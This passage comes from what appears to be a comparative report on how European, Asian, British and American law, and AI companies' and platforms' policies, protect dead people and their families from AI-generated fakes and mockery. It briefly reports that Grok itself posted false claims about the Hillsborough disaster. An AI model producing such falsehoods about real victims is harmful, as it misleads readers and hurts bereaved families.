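| Consent to pictures, section 22 | Spouse or partner and children, otherwise parents | An order to stop or delete | Ten years |
| Commercial value of name and image | Heirs | An order to stop, and money | Ten years |
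| Section 189 | Close relatives, by complaint to prosecutors | A fine or prison for the offender | No fixed term |

### Where the relatives sue for themselves

Swiss law protects the dead only through the rights of their living relatives. A Swiss mother sued a newspaper that had published the name and photographs of her daughter, who had died in a bathing accident. In 2014 the Federal Supreme Court decided against her because she had not shown concretely how the publication violated her own personality rights. Although she sued in her own name, the judges thought she was really trying to enforce her daughter's rights, which had ended when her daughter died. According to Özgü, the intrusion has to reach a certain intensity, and it is not enough that relatives find a publication deeply hurtful.

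If Denise Fergus brought such a claim, she might do better than the Swiss mother, because the clip that mentioned her wrong turn was about her as well as her son. Crecente's father would find it harder, since the chatbot of his daughter did not mention him.

The Swiss approach also leaves a gap where no relatives exist or none wants to sue. Özgü reports that supporters of the German theory see an advantage in protection that belongs to the dead person and doesn't depend on the family. In practice, someone still has to bring the case. People in Germany can appoint a friend to do this, but few murder victims will have done so.

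Swiss criminal law lets relatives file a complaint when someone defames a person who died up to 30 years earlier. Swiss lawyers disagree about whether this protects the dead person's honour or the family's feelings. Historians and journalists have to take the rule into account when they write about the recently dead.

France has a similar starting point. Its courts hold that the right to privacy ends at death, and under the press law of 1881 defaming the dead is an offence only if the author meant to harm the honour of living heirs or spouses. Someone who mocked a murder victim to amuse strangers, without thinking of the family, would probably not be guilty of this offence. Since 2008 the French Civil Code has required respect for the human body after death, but a synthetic video doesn't involve the body.

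Spanish law provides most thoroughly for people who leave no relative to sue. Under a 1982 law, people can name someone in their will to defend their honour, privacy and image. If they named nobody, their spouse, descendants, parents or siblings can sue, and if none of them is alive, the public prosecutor can, for up to 80 years after the death. Relatives can also recover damages for the moral injury. If a child were killed by his only parent, a Spanish prosecutor could still act for him, but in Switzerland there might be nobody who could.

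### Falsity and politics in East Asia

Article 994 of China's Civil Code, in force since 2021, protects a dead person's name, likeness, reputation, honour, privacy and remains. The spouse, children and parents can sue, and other close relatives can do so only if none of them is alive. Protection has no fixed term and lasts as long as any of these relatives is alive. Relatives can claim for their own mental distress, which a German family suing over the dead person's dignity cannot do. They also don't have to prove that anyone lied, because misusing or disfiguring a likeness can be enough. The article fits cases like the videos strangers made of the singer Qiao Renliang, which his family opposed.

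China protects some of its dead more than others. Prosecutors can sue over insults to "heroes and martyrs" when a family does not, and slandering them has been a crime since 2021. In May of that year, a Nanjing court sentenced the blogger Qiu Ziming to eight months in prison for posts that questioned the official account of soldiers killed in a border clash with India, though he had not mocked anyone's death. Officials used respect for the dead to suppress a political subject, as Russia did when it withdrew the licence of the film *The Death of Stalin*.

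In Japan and South Korea, the crime of defaming the dead requires a false statement of fact. South Korean law allows up to two years in prison for it, and in both countries relatives normally have to complain before prosecutors act. The video that falsely attributed an affair to Renée Good might qualify, but the one in which she sings as she drives away contains no factual claim. This distinction is close to Kant's view that the dead have a right against lies but not against ridicule. In Japan, relatives can also sue in civil court over injury to their own feelings of reverence for the dead.

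### What the European Court of Human Rights protects

Most European states, including all those above, have signed the European Convention on Human Rights, so their courts have to balance free expression under Article 10 against respect for private life under Article 8. The European Court of Human Rights has not given the dead an Article 8 right. In *Jäggi v. Switzerland* (2006) an elderly man wanted a DNA sample from the remains of the man he believed to be his father. The judges held that taking it could not harm the dead man's private life. According to the summary in *Is there (digital) life after death?* (2018), a post from the Berlin internet research institute HIIG, the dead have no right to privacy unless it is connected to that of living people.

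The European Court of Human Rights has accepted in several cases that an attack on a dead relative's reputation can affect a person's own private life. One is *Putistin v. Ukraine* (2013), which it later relied on in the *Perinçek* judgment. Vladlen Putistin's father had played in the "Death Match", a football match in occupied Kyiv in 1942, and a newspaper article had hinted at collaboration. Putistin lost because the article had not named his father and few readers would have made the link.

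Stalin's grandson, Yevgeny Dzhugashvili, complained to the European Court of Human Rights that Russian courts had failed to protect his grandfather from a newspaper that blamed Stalin for mass murder. In *Dzhugashvili v. Russia* (2014) the Court rejected the complaint without a full hearing. It held that he could not rely on Stalin's rights. On his own rights, it distinguished between defaming a private person, whose reputation is part of a family's identity, and criticising a leader who had exposed himself to scrutiny by taking power. Most victims of degrading fabrications are private people, whose families this distinction protects. In *M.L. v. Slovakia* (2021) a mother won because the Slovak courts had not adequately protected her from lurid tabloid stories about her dead son, a parish priest, even though he had criminal convictions.

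In *Hachette Filipacchi Associés v. France* (2007), by contrast, a publisher complained that a state had gone too far in protecting a dead man's family. A gunman had murdered Claude Érignac, the French government's prefect in Corsica, in February 1998. Thirteen days later the magazine *Paris Match* printed a photograph of his body lying in the street. His widow and children sued, and French judges ordered the magazine to print a statement that it had published the picture without the family's consent. The European Court found no breach of free expression, because the family were in mourning and the penalty was mild.

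That photograph was genuine and showed an event of great public importance. If a state may protect a grieving family from it, a state may surely protect a family from an invented scene that mocks a private person. But the Court mostly sets limits on what national courts may do, so relatives who rely on its case law still need a national law under which to bring a claim.

### Denmark's right against digital replicas

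European data protection law covers only the living, so it does little to protect the dead. According to HIIG, member states may extend it to the dead and have made very different choices. Legislators have therefore begun to write rules specifically for digital replicas, and Denmark's plan has attracted the most attention.

Nine Danish parties agreed on the plan in June 2025. The government first expected the law to take effect in 2026, and EPRS (2026), the European Parliament's research service, still gave July 2026 as the date. The culture minister, Zenia Stampe, introduced the bill only on 8 October 2026 and hoped it would take effect at the new year, according to B.T.'s *Kulturminister vil forbyde at dele AI-kopier af personer* (2026).

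An earlier government text, *Draft act amending the Copyright Act*, would prohibit making a realistic digital imitation of a person's appearance, voice or movements available to the public without that person's consent. The right would protect everyone, including foreigners, and performers would get an additional right over their performances. Protection would last until 50 years after the year of death. Anyone who shared such an imitation would have to prove that they had consent, and a lack of harmful intent would not excuse them.

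The ministry explains in its notes that it chose 50 years because a realistic imitation soon after a death may offend the surviving relatives, and many imitations over a longer period could distort a society's picture of its own past, but a permanent right would restrict expression too much. James Bulger died in 1993, so the term would protect his likeness until the end of 2043, whereas the German relatives' right over pictures would have expired in 2003.

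The draft is less clear about who would enforce the right after a death. It requires the consent of "the person being imitated", who can no longer give it, and section 73a, which contains the general right, doesn't name anyone to consent instead. Close relatives would presumably act, since the notes justify the term of protection partly by their feelings.

The Danish draft attaches no criminal penalty to the general right. Its main purpose is to make unauthorised replicas illegal content under the EU's Digital Services Act, which requires platforms to deal with notices about such content and exposes them to fines for ignoring the notices. One of the plan's limits is that a replica a platform removes in Denmark can stay visible elsewhere, as the Danish culture ministry acknowledged when it announced the agreement.

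Critics object to putting the right in copyright law. In a question recorded in Folketinget's *Kulturudvalget (KUU) Alm. del* (2025), a member of the Danish parliament cited the legal scholar Bernt Hugenholtz, who had called the Danish and Dutch proposals the right idea in the wrong legal framework. Copyright exists largely to help people share and sell creative work through licences, but this right is meant to stop sharing. The objection has some force for the dead, since the Dietrich rulings show that different people can end up holding a saleable right and a right to dignity. In its explanatory notes, the ministry defends the choice on the grounds that the right is closely related to the new protection for performers and that the Copyright Act already regulates much of the material used to make imitations.

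Cyprus has already adopted a version of the Danish right. Wolters Kluwer's *Identity in the Age of Synthetic Doubles* reports that it also covers everyone's physical features for 50 years after death, and that the legislature passed it without public consultation or debate. In the Netherlands, MP Rosemarijn Dral has proposed a law against deepfakes. Visser (2026) compares this proposal with the Danish plan in *The Dutch and Danish proposals for legislation on deepfakes*.

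In July 2025 the Bundesrat, which represents the German states, reintroduced a bill to make it a crime to share realistic computer-made media that violate someone's personality rights. The bill would cover the dead only where the violation is serious. In January 2026 the Spanish government approved a preliminary draft that would update the 1982 law to cover AI imitations and let people use their wills to forbid commercial uses of their likeness.

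### One video under two laws

Suppose Marian, the murdered woman whose likeness jokes about her own killing, lived in Cologne, and a stranger in Germany posted the video three weeks after her funeral. Her husband could ask a court for an urgent order to take it down. His simplest argument is under Section 22, because the video shows a recognisable picture of his wife and he never agreed to it. The maker might reply that the murder was in the news, but reporting on a murder doesn't require a fake of the victim, and a court would probably put the husband's interest first anyway.

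The husband could also rely on Marian's dignity. The maker would call the video satire, which has wide protection in Germany. But satire usually targets someone for something they did, and the only joke here is that Marian died. A judge could well find that the video degrades her, and then the maker's freedom of expression could not protect it. The husband could also file a criminal complaint under section 189 within three months of learning who made the video.

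He would probably recover his legal costs but no compensation for the insult to Marian. If the stranger had used her face to advertise a product, her heirs could claim a fee, though an unknown woman's face has little market value. If Marian had left only a sister, the sister would have to rely on the broader claim to dignity, because section 22 does not list siblings.

Suppose instead that Marian lived in Aarhus and that the bill became law with the terms of the earlier draft. Her husband could notify the platform, which would have to deal with the notice, and he would not need to show that the video degraded her. The maker's best defence would be the exception for satire and parody, which the October bill keeps unless the imitation is seriously dangerous misinformation, according to Euronews' *Denmark introduces bill to protect people’s faces and voices from deepfakes* (2026). The explanatory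 notes to the *Draft act amending the Copyright Act* define satire as a clear expression of "humour, entertainment or ridicule". They also treat an imitation as less of a problem the more obvious it is that the scene could not have happened. This would help the maker, because a dead woman could not joke about her own murder. A prominent label would also help.

In the husband's favour, a private person doesn't have to tolerate as much as a politician, and judges could decide that a video with no point beyond cruelty is not mainly satire. But the Danish right mainly protects against people mistaking a fake for reality, so the more grotesque the mockery, the weaker his claim might be. Danish criminal law could serve him better. It already punishes attacks on a dead person's honour made within 20 years of the death, though he would normally have to bring the prosecution himself.

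A quieter fake would be easier to challenge under Danish law than German law. If the video showed Marian calmly explaining that she had provoked her killer, viewers might believe it, and the Danish right would apply almost exactly as its drafters intended. If her husband relied on dignity in Germany, he would have to argue that the lie grossly distorted her life, which it probably did. An order from either country that bound the platform only within its borders would leave the video visible to Marian's relatives in London or Chicago.

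## What can the bereaved do in British and American law?

Nobody can defame the dead under British or American law. If Marian's husband sued for libel in London or Chicago, a judge would dismiss the claim even if the video of her was cruel or false. The English judge James Fitzjames Stephen gave the reason in *R v Ensor* (1887), the trial of a man who had published a mock epitaph for a dead Cardiff politician: "The dead have no rights and can suffer no wrongs." American judges have been less sure that the dead cannot be wronged. *The Resurrection Will Not Be Televised* (P'ng, 2024) quotes a 1910 California court that condemned malicious attacks on the memory of the dead, but held that they do a relative no special damage and so belong in the criminal courts. Those courts offer little help now, because most American states have dropped criminal libel and Parliament abolished it for England,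 Wales and Northern Ireland in 2009.

The rule also has a practical justification. If relatives could sue over an ancestor's reputation, biographers would face claims from people who disliked the truth, long after the best witness had died. In 1975 an official committee on English defamation law suggested letting close relatives sue within five years of a death, but not for damages. Parliament never adopted the proposal. In Scotland, Margaret and James Watson campaigned for a change after press articles about their daughter Diane, whom another girl had stabbed to death at her Glasgow school in 1991. The Scottish Parliament kept the rule when it rewrote defamation law in 2021.

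The TikTok video about Renée Good invented an affair between her and Jonathan Ross, the officer who killed her. Ross is alive, so he could in principle sue over that lie, but Good's family cannot sue on her behalf. Relatives can sue only if the falsehood also concerns them. P'ng adds that a libel claim would often fail even if the dead could bring one, because a maker who labels a video as fake or as parody has not asserted anything.

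### Leaked pictures of the dead

American relatives have a stronger legal claim when someone exposes a real picture of the body. Wall (2022), in *A Privacy Torts Solution to Postmortem Deepfakes*, describes a general "no relational right" rule, under which nobody can sue over an invasion of another person's privacy, even that of a dead child. Judges have made an exception for death images, on the theory that exposing them invades the relatives' own privacy. Georgia's highest court allowed such a claim in 1930, when parents sued over a photograph of their dead child.

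The US Supreme Court took up the idea in *National Archives v. Favish* (2004). Vincent Foster, a lawyer in Bill Clinton's White House, had shot himself in 1993, and Allan Favish, who doubted the official account, asked for photographs of the scene under the Freedom of Information Act. The justices let the government refuse, holding that families have a stake in "honoring and mourning their dead" and in resisting public exploitation that intrudes on their grief. But the ruling covered only what the government may withhold and gave the Fosters no right to sue a newspaper or a website.

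Brenda Marsh sought damages for a violation of that interest. Her two-year-old son died in 1983, and a San Diego prosecutor who had worked on the case copied autopsy photographs and later gave one to the press. In *Marsh v. County of San Diego* (2012), a federal appeals court held that the Constitution protects a parent's control over images of a dead child from gratuitous exposure by the government. Marsh still lost, because American officials are immune from damages unless the right they violated was clearly established when they acted, and this one wasn't.

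The parents of Nikki Catsouras succeeded under ordinary tort law. She died in a car crash in California in 2006, aged 18. Two highway patrol employees emailed photographs of her body to their own friends and family at Halloween, the pictures spread online, and strangers sent them to her father. A state appeal court ruled in 2010 that the family could sue for invasion of privacy, and the highway patrol later settled for more than $2 million. Vanessa Bryant, whose husband Kobe and daughter Gianna died in a helicopter crash in 2020, sued Los Angeles County over photographs its employees had shared. The county settled with her for nearly $29 million in 2023.

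### When the picture is invented

Marsh, Bryant and the Catsouras family all sued over officials who had misused real photographs. The Constitution doesn't restrain private people, but tort law does, so *Catsouras* is a better precedent for a family suing a stranger who generated a video. P'ng thinks the decision's reasoning extends to synthetic media, which bring the dead back into view after their families have laid them to rest. That describes the injury well, but a judge would still have to accept that an invented scene can invade someone's privacy even though it reveals nothing about anyone.

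Florida's highest court came close to recognising a dead person's own privacy in *Weaver v. Myers* (2017). It held that a widow suing over her husband's medical care could use his right to privacy to keep irrelevant records from the other side, since death does not destroy the right retroactively. Nwabueze and White point out that the court limited this protection to private information that existed during his life. It would therefore not cover a video made after a person's death.

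Another privacy tort, false light, covers highly offensive publicity that gives a false picture of someone, if the publisher knew the picture was false or recklessly ignored the possibility. In 1974 the Supreme Court upheld damages for Margaret Cantrell, whose husband had died in a bridge collapse, after a newspaper reporter falsely described seeing her and the expression on her face. She won because the false description was of her, and she would have had no claim if the reporter had instead invented her husband's last words.

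### Distress and free speech

Relatives can also sue for intentional infliction of emotional distress. They have to show that the defendant behaved outrageously, that he meant to cause severe distress or recklessly risked it, and that they suffered it. P'ng is somewhat encouraged that families have successfully sued funeral homes and crematoria for mishandling remains. But many courts ask whether the defendant directed the conduct at the relative, or at least did it in the relative's presence, and someone who posts a video for strangers can argue that he did neither.

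Free speech is the larger obstacle. In 1983 *Hustler* magazine printed a mock advertisement in which the preacher Jerry Falwell appeared to describe drunken sex with his mother, who had died several years earlier. Although the advertisement also degraded his mother, only Falwell could sue. A jury awarded him damages for distress, but the Supreme Court unanimously overturned the award in *Hustler v. Falwell* (1988). The justices held that a public figure can't recover for the distress a parody causes unless it contains a false statement of fact that the publisher knew was false or published with reckless disregard for the truth. They thought "outrageousness" was too subjective a test because jurors could use it to punish opinions they disliked.

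Albert Snyder was a private citizen whose son Matthew, a US marine, died in Iraq in 2006. Members of the Westboro Baptist Church picketed near the funeral with signs thanking God for dead soldiers. Snyder saw only the tops of the signs that day and learned what they said from the television news. He sued, and a jury awarded him nearly $11 million. In *Snyder v. Phelps* (2011) the Supreme Court ruled, eight to one, that he was entitled to none of it, because the picketers had spoken about public issues, peacefully and on public land. Justice Samuel Alito dissented, arguing that the church had brutally attacked a private family.

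Marian's husband would have a stronger case than Snyder, since he is a private person and a joke about her killing contributes to no debate. The maker would reply that murder is always a matter of public concern. Renée Good's relatives would find that argument harder to answer, because her death set off a national dispute about immigration enforcement. The *Snyder* decision is therefore least helpful to families whose losses have become political. The decision would matter less if the maker sent the video directly to a relative, since that is closer to harassment than to debate. *Deepfakes, the Right of Publicity, and the Right to One's Own Image* (Karabegovic, 2026) concludes that European Union law protects people more broadly than American law, especially on social media, though judges in both systems have to weigh free expression.

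A family with a good claim against the maker may also be unable to find that person. Suing the website instead rarely works, because Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act generally protects platforms from liability for what their users post.

### A face as property

American heirs have a firmer claim when the dead person's likeness had commercial value. The right of publicity lets people control commercial uses of their identity, and in many states it passes to their heirs like other property. P'ng counts 33 states that recognise the right and 27 that extend it to the dead. Courts and legislatures developed the post-mortem right largely for celebrities. Georgia's highest court upheld it in 1982, in a dispute over plastic busts of Martin Luther King, and Tennessee wrote it into law after a federal court ruled that Elvis Presley's rights in his image ended when he died.

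Several states have added rules on digital replicas, among them California, New York and Tennessee.

| State | Which dead people | How long | Replicas covered | Money |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California (AB 1836, in force 2025) | Those whose likeness had commercial value at death or because of it | 70 years | Realistic replicas in audiovisual works and sound recordings | At least $10,000 |
| New York (as passed in 2020) | Performers, for replicas | 40 years | Scripted works and live musical performances | At least $2,000 |
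| Tennessee (ELVIS Act, 2024) | Everyone | Ten years, longer if someone keeps using the likeness commercially | Any publication by someone who knows it is unauthorised | Losses and the maker's profits |

All three make exceptions for news, satire and comment. California also exempts biographical works unless they give the false impression that the dead person took part. New York's law as passed in 2020 exempted anyone who added a conspicuous disclaimer, and Wall objects that adding one takes almost no effort.

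The California and New York laws don't cover most victims. Marian never acted or sang for a living, and nobody would have paid to use her face. California's phrase "because of" might help relatives of someone whom a killing made famous, but they would have to argue that the murder had given her face a market value. Under California law, relatives also can't recover damages for anything that happened before they registered their claim with the state, and few newly bereaved families will think of doing that. Tennessee's 2024 law goes further. It doesn't require the maker to have a commercial purpose, so an ordinary family there could sue over a mocking video for ten years after the death.

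### Congress and the dead

No federal law protects a person's likeness in general (Cole and Borchard, *Proposed Federal Act Would Protect Individuals Against AI-Generated Fakes*, 2026). The NO FAKES Act would change this, and it cleared the Senate Judiciary Committee by a unanimous voice vote on 18 June 2026 (Donaldson, 2026). A few senators had raised concerns about free speech but thought they could resolve them before a full vote (Law360, *Bill For AI Deepfake Reporting System Clears Senate Panel*). On 30 September one of the sponsors, Marsha Blackburn, brought the bill to the Senate floor, where her fellow Republican Ted Cruz blocked it (Raw Story, *Ted Cruz torpedoes fellow Republican's signature bill on the Senate floor*, 2026).

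As introduced in May, the U.S. Senate's *NO FAKES Act of 2026* defines an individual as "a human being, living or dead". Relatives would not have to show that the dead person had earned money from their face. They could demand at least $5,000 from a private person for each work containing an unauthorised replica, and labelling it as AI-made would be no defence. Platforms that received a valid notice would have to remove the work, and those that mainly share users' uploads with the public would also have to remove matching copies uploaded later. The bill makes exceptions for news, scholarship, satire and parody, but not for replicas that show sexually explicit conduct. The Senate Judiciary Committee later replaced the text, but a committee draft kept the rule that the right survives death whether or not the person had used it commercially.

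The May text has three gaps that matter to families like those in this report. It applies only to realistic voices and images, so it would not cover Grok's written posts about Hillsborough. It exempts companies that offer general image and video generators, unless they design or market a product mainly to make unauthorised replicas of particular people. The right lasts only ten years after a death, unless the holder has recently made authorised public use of the likeness in commerce and applies to renew it, up to a limit of 70 years. Jennifer Crecente died in 2006, so her father's right would have ended in 2016. To renew the right, parents who want to stop strangers using their child's likeness would have to authorise public commercial use of it themselves.

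The Take It Down Act, which became law in May 2025, covers only intimate images. It is a crime to publish one of an identifiable person without consent, even if a computer made it, and since May 2026 platforms have had to remove such images within 48 hours of a valid request. The Act doesn't mention the dead, although Congress knew how to include them, since a 2022 federal law on genuine intimate images expressly lets a representative sue for someone who has died. For fabricated images of adults, prosecutors must prove that the publisher intended to harm the person depicted or did harm them, so a criminal court would have to decide whether a dead person can be harmed. The picture of Renée Good in a bikini probably fell outside the Act, because the Act's definition of an intimate image requires nudity or sexual conduct.

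### Two proposals for reform

P'ng would fill the gaps with a federal version of appropriation, the tort of using someone's name or likeness for one's own benefit. Close relatives could sue over the use of a dead person's name or likeness, and courts could award a nominal sum where the maker earned nothing. If the maker were anonymous or abroad, relatives could sue the video itself, as trademark owners can already sue a domain name registered by a squatter, and get a court order to remove it. P'ng would also stop heirs from inheriting the right to sell deepfakes of someone who had not agreed in writing.

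This proposal suits Drew Crecente, since whoever made the chatbot of his daughter used her name and photograph without insulting her. The rule on written consent also addresses a danger in the publicity statutes, which let heirs license a degrading replica for profit as well as forbid one. The "benefit" need not be financial. P'ng cites a case in which a Florida federal court refused to dismiss a claim against the basketball player Shaquille O'Neal, who had allegedly mocked a disabled man's appearance online partly for attention. But a kind portrait and a cruel one would both count as appropriation, so courts would have to rely almost entirely on the exceptions for protected speech to distinguish them, and P'ng leaves those exceptions to existing law. P'ng also assumes that commercial deepfakes of the dead are inherently misleading and therefore unprotected, though clearly labelled ones do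 not mislead people.

Wall would instead extend the tort of false light to the dead. Relatives could sue if a reasonable person would find the video highly offensive, with exemptions for artistic and political works and for anyone who had the dead person's consent. A realistic video in which Marian calmly explains that she provoked her killer would meet the offensiveness test, but the clip of Tupac Shakur living in Cuba would not, and the mistaken police portraits probably wouldn't either.

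It would work less well against open mockery. Viewers who know that a dead woman can't joke about her own murder won't believe anything false about her, although Wall treats every deepfake as false by nature. The exemption for political works might also protect most of the videos of Renée Good. Since 2021, federal courts have required an injury that resembles one the common law recognised. Wall foresees this difficulty and suggests comparing these claims to defamation, but the comparison is weak because the common law never let relatives sue for defamation of the dead. Wall's other suggestion, to use state courts, is sounder.

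Legislators who adopt either proposal will have to deal with *Hustler v. Falwell*. A ban on deception alone would not cover insults that are labelled as fake, and a ban on outrageous mockery would require jurors to apply a test that the Supreme Court distrusts. Requiring consent for any realistic replica avoids both problems, but such a law needs an exception for satire, and people who mock the dead will use satire as their first defence.

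### What Britain offers

English law gives relatives fewer civil claims than American law but criminalises more cruel speech. It has no general right to one's own image, as Nwabueze and White note, though doctors must keep patients' secrets after death and copyright lasts for 70 years after an author dies. One of the strongest judicial statements in favour of the dead came in the case of Tony Bland, whom the Hillsborough crush had left permanently unconscious. Lord Hoffmann said that people respect the memory of the dead because they think it "an offence against the dead themselves" not to, but his remark does not give the Hillsborough families a legal claim.

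The London law firm Mishcon de Reya suggests copyright as one route in *Deepfakes of the deceased* (2025). A mother who photographed her late child owns the copyright in the picture, so if a stranger animates it, she can ask the platform to remove the copy, in Britain or the United States. This route fails if a school photographer or a newspaper took the picture, and the stranger may argue that the animation is a parody.

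Relatives can sue for harassment if someone targets them more than once. Martin Hibbert and his daughter Eve survived the Manchester Arena bomb with serious disabilities. Richard Hall wrote about them, secretly filmed Eve, and published a book and videos claiming that the attack was staged. In 2024 the Hibberts won a harassment claim against him, and the High Court awarded them £45,000. A father who finds one clip of his dead son on a stranger's account would struggle to show that its maker was targeting him.

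The criminal law reaches further. Under the Communications Act 2003 it is an offence to send a "grossly offensive" message over a public network, and the Malicious Communications Act 1988 covers such messages when the sender aims to cause distress. In 2011 a court jailed Sean Duffy for 18 weeks for taunting the families of dead teenagers online. One of them, Natasha MacBryde, had killed herself at 15, and Duffy had made a video that put her face on a cartoon train. Someone who generated a far more realistic version today could commit the same offence. Public order law can also protect a mourning community. In 2023 a court fined James White £1,000 and banned him from football matches for four years for attending the FA Cup final in a shirt that mocked the Hillsborough dead.

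These offences can criminalise too much speech. In 2022 a Scottish court ordered Joseph Kelly to do 150 hours of unpaid work for an abusive tweet about Captain Sir Tom Moore, a veteran who had raised millions for health charities. Kelly, who had few followers, posted the tweet the day after Moore died and deleted it within half an hour. An American court would almost certainly have protected the tweet.

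The Online Safety Act 2023 made it an offence to knowingly send false information in order to cause real psychological or physical harm to those likely to see it. It also made platforms responsible for assessing and removing illegal content. In November 2024 Ofcom, the regulator, confirmed that the Act covers chatbots that users create and share, after people made bots of Molly Russell, who took her own life at 14, and Brianna Ghey, who was murdered at 16. But a platform's duty to protect adults mostly covers criminal material, because the government dropped a plan to regulate material that was legal but harmful to adults.

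When Denise Fergus asked for a new law on AI clips of murder victims, a government spokesperson told the BBC in 2025 that the Online Safety Act already treats such videos as illegal where someone commits an offence, and that platforms should remove them swiftly. But the clips of her son are sentimental in tone, and one maker said they did not mean to offend. A prosecutor would find it hard to prove that they did, or to persuade a court that a pitiful talking child is grossly offensive. Later that year Mishcon de Reya saw no sign that ministers planned to extend the newer offences on intimate deepfakes to other harmful fakes, or to protect the dead and their families.

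## What do model makers and platforms allow today?

Where the law gives a family no recourse, companies' own rules determine what strangers can do with a dead person's face. A model policy governs what an AI system will generate, and a platform policy governs what users may post. Google has both kinds because it makes video models and owns YouTube.

Most published model policies set rules for customers, who may lose their accounts for breaking them. These policies don't show which requests the system refuses, because that depends on training and filters, which companies seldom describe in detail. A company can therefore prohibit something its product readily does.

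### Five model makers

Google's main usage policy mentions the dead, but those of OpenAI, Anthropic and the company behind Grok do not. Google's *Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy* (2024) forbids impersonating an individual "living or dead" in order to deceive, unless the user explicitly discloses it. The rule therefore doesn't cover a clip that its maker labels as AI, or one too absurd to fool anybody, such as a clip of Renée Good joking about her own shooting. Google also forbids harassment and "the insulting of others", which would cover the Good clip if "others" includes the dead, but Google doesn't say whether it does.

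OpenAI's current *Usage policies* (2026), which took effect on 20 November 2026, forbid customers to harass or defame people, or to use someone's likeness without consent "in ways that could confuse authenticity". Most people who have died never had the chance to consent, so the likeness rule either forbids every convincing replica of them or doesn't cover them. OpenAI's own conduct suggests that it doesn't cover them. When the company launched Sora 2 in 2025, it let users make videos of dead public figures, even though the model's system card (its safety report) listed using another person's likeness without permission among the prohibited acts.

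Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, doesn't mention the dead either, but it comes closer to prohibiting mockery of a death. Its *Usage Policy* bars users from humiliating people or "celebrat[ing] the suffering" of individuals. It also bars misleading information about groups or events, which would cover the false accusation against Liverpool's supporters even though that accusation names nobody. The policy allows "clearly disclosed parody, satire, or fiction", but only as an exception to its ban on impersonation, so as written the exception would not excuse someone who wanted help humiliating a murder victim.

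The company behind Grok now publishes its rules as SpaceXSI. Its *Acceptable Use Policy* (2026), in force since 14 August, bars users from undressing real people in pictures or showing them in a sexual context, which should cover what users did to Good's photographs in January. It also bars them from depicting a person "in a defamatory manner" or in a false light. American courts have generally reserved both legal terms for the living, so a strict reader could conclude that this rule does not protect the dead. Five months after Grok's posts about Hillsborough and Munich, the company had added nothing about disasters or their victims. The policy also binds only users, and the lie about Hillsborough came from Grok itself.

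Character.AI, where someone made the chatbot of Jennifer Crecente, has the broadest rule on imitation. According to ConductAtlas' *Impersonation Prohibition*, an analysis of the company's guidelines, users may not create characters that impersonate real people, famous or private, without their permission. Yet Hwb's *Character.AI*, the Welsh government's guide for families, says that characters can be based on real people.

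| Maker | Closest rule to mocking a death | Rule on imitating a real person | Stated exceptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | No harassing or insulting others | No undisclosed impersonation meant to deceive, "living or dead" | Education, documentary, science, art, or substantial public benefit |
| OpenAI | No harassment or defamation | No likeness without consent if it could pass as real | Partners that OpenAI approves case by case |
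| Anthropic | No humiliating people or celebrating their suffering | No misleading impersonation | Disclosed parody, satire or fiction |
| SpaceXSI (Grok) | No defamatory or false depiction | No deceptive impersonation or sexualised likeness | None for depictions of people |
| Character.AI | No harassment or defamatory content | No impersonation without permission | Permission |

The rules on children are strict, but in the first four policies they deal mainly with sexual exploitation, grooming and products that children use. Someone who generates a depiction of a murdered two-year-old calmly describing his own abduction breaks none of these rules. Those four policies also have no procedure for relatives. SpaceXSI offers a report button inside Grok and an email address.

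Smaller companies have gone much further. JanitorAI, which hosts role-play chatbots, updated its *Real Life Tragedies* rules in June 2026. They forbid any depiction of real victims of crime or their families, "even if presented as parody or satire". This rule is clear and applies even if no family complains, but it is so broad that it would forbid a serious memorial to a murder victim as well as a cruel joke. JanitorAI also bans all true-crime material and anything involving the Holocaust, though it lets characters take part in wars before 1914. Because the rule on victims concerns crime, it does not clearly cover the passengers who died at Munich.

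### How OpenAI's rule on the dead changed

OpenAI revised its treatment of the dead several times in the seven months that the Sora app existed. In *Launching Sora responsibly* (2025), published on launch day, OpenAI said that safety was "built in from the very start". Living people could appear only if they had recorded themselves, and they decided who could use the recording. OpenAI also promised to block public figures. Futurism pointed out that this left a gap for the dead, and Android Authority reports that a company spokesperson confirmed to PCMag that historical figures were allowed.

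OpenAI made its first concession about a week later, on 8 October, when it said that representatives of "recently deceased" public figures could ask it not to use those figures' likenesses, according to Axios' *OpenAI's Sora deepfakes of Robin Williams, George Carlin spark outrage* (2025). It didn't say how recent a death had to be. Robin Williams had been dead for 11 years and the comedian George Carlin for 17. Carlin's daughter, Kelly Carlin-McCall, was getting daily emails about videos of her father, and called the effort to combat the videos "overwhelming, and depressing".

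OpenAI paused videos of Martin Luther King, who died in 1968, after his estate complained. In a joint statement with the estate on 16 October 2025, it said it was strengthening its safeguards for historical figures. Any estate can now ask OpenAI not to use a dead person's likeness, even if the person did not die recently, Fortune reports. OpenAI also accepted that famous people and their relatives should have the final say over their likenesses.

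That principle is in tension with the free-speech interest that OpenAI affirmed in the same statement, because an estate with the final say can block fair satire as easily as abuse. OpenAI also didn't apply the principle by default, since users could depict a dead person until somebody objected. On the day of the announcement, Tom's Guide's *Sora 2 under fire over disrespectful MLK content* found that disrespectful videos of Michael Jackson, Kobe Bryant and John F. Kennedy were still circulating. *Forgiveness Before Permission*, an article on the University of Miami Law Review's site, criticised the company for still allowing depictions of celebrities as long as they were dead. In November the consumer group Public Citizen demanded that OpenAI withdraw Sora 2. By then OpenAI had restricted some depictions of dead public figures, but Fortune (2025) notes that it acted only after an outcry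 from estates and an actors' union.

OpenAI published its last set of Sora rules, *Creating with Sora safely* (2026), on 23 March 2026. The company again said that it took measures to block public figures, but this time it did not mention historical ones. It also let users animate photographs of family and friends if they attested that the people in them had consented. A widow could not truthfully attest to this if her husband had died without discussing it. A stranger could lie, and would then face only OpenAI's filters, which the company described as particularly strict for such videos.

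The next day OpenAI announced that it would close Sora. Axios' *OpenAI to discontinue Sora video app* (2026) attributes the decision to a shortage of computing power and a wish to focus on fewer products, and does not suggest that complaints about depictions of the dead played a part. The company also dropped video generation from ChatGPT, according to Axios' *OpenAI pivots from consumer hype to business reality* (2026). The app closed on 26 April, but OpenAI scheduled the API, which lets other companies' software use the model, to run until 24 September.

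OpenAI's offer to estates was part of Sora, which no longer exists, and the company's current usage policies contain no similar offer. Some Sora users had already moved to rivals such as Google's Veo 3. Google's rule on impersonating the dead requires only that users disclose the fake.

### What the platforms forbid

YouTube has the most specific rule of any large platform, written in response to the videos in which murdered children narrate their deaths. Gizmodo reports that YouTube acted in January 2024, after such videos had drawn millions of views. The rule first banned realistic simulations of dead children, or of victims of deadly or major violent events, describing what had happened to them. YouTube's *Harassment & cyberbullying policies* now covers all "deceased or abused individuals", whatever their age and however they died.

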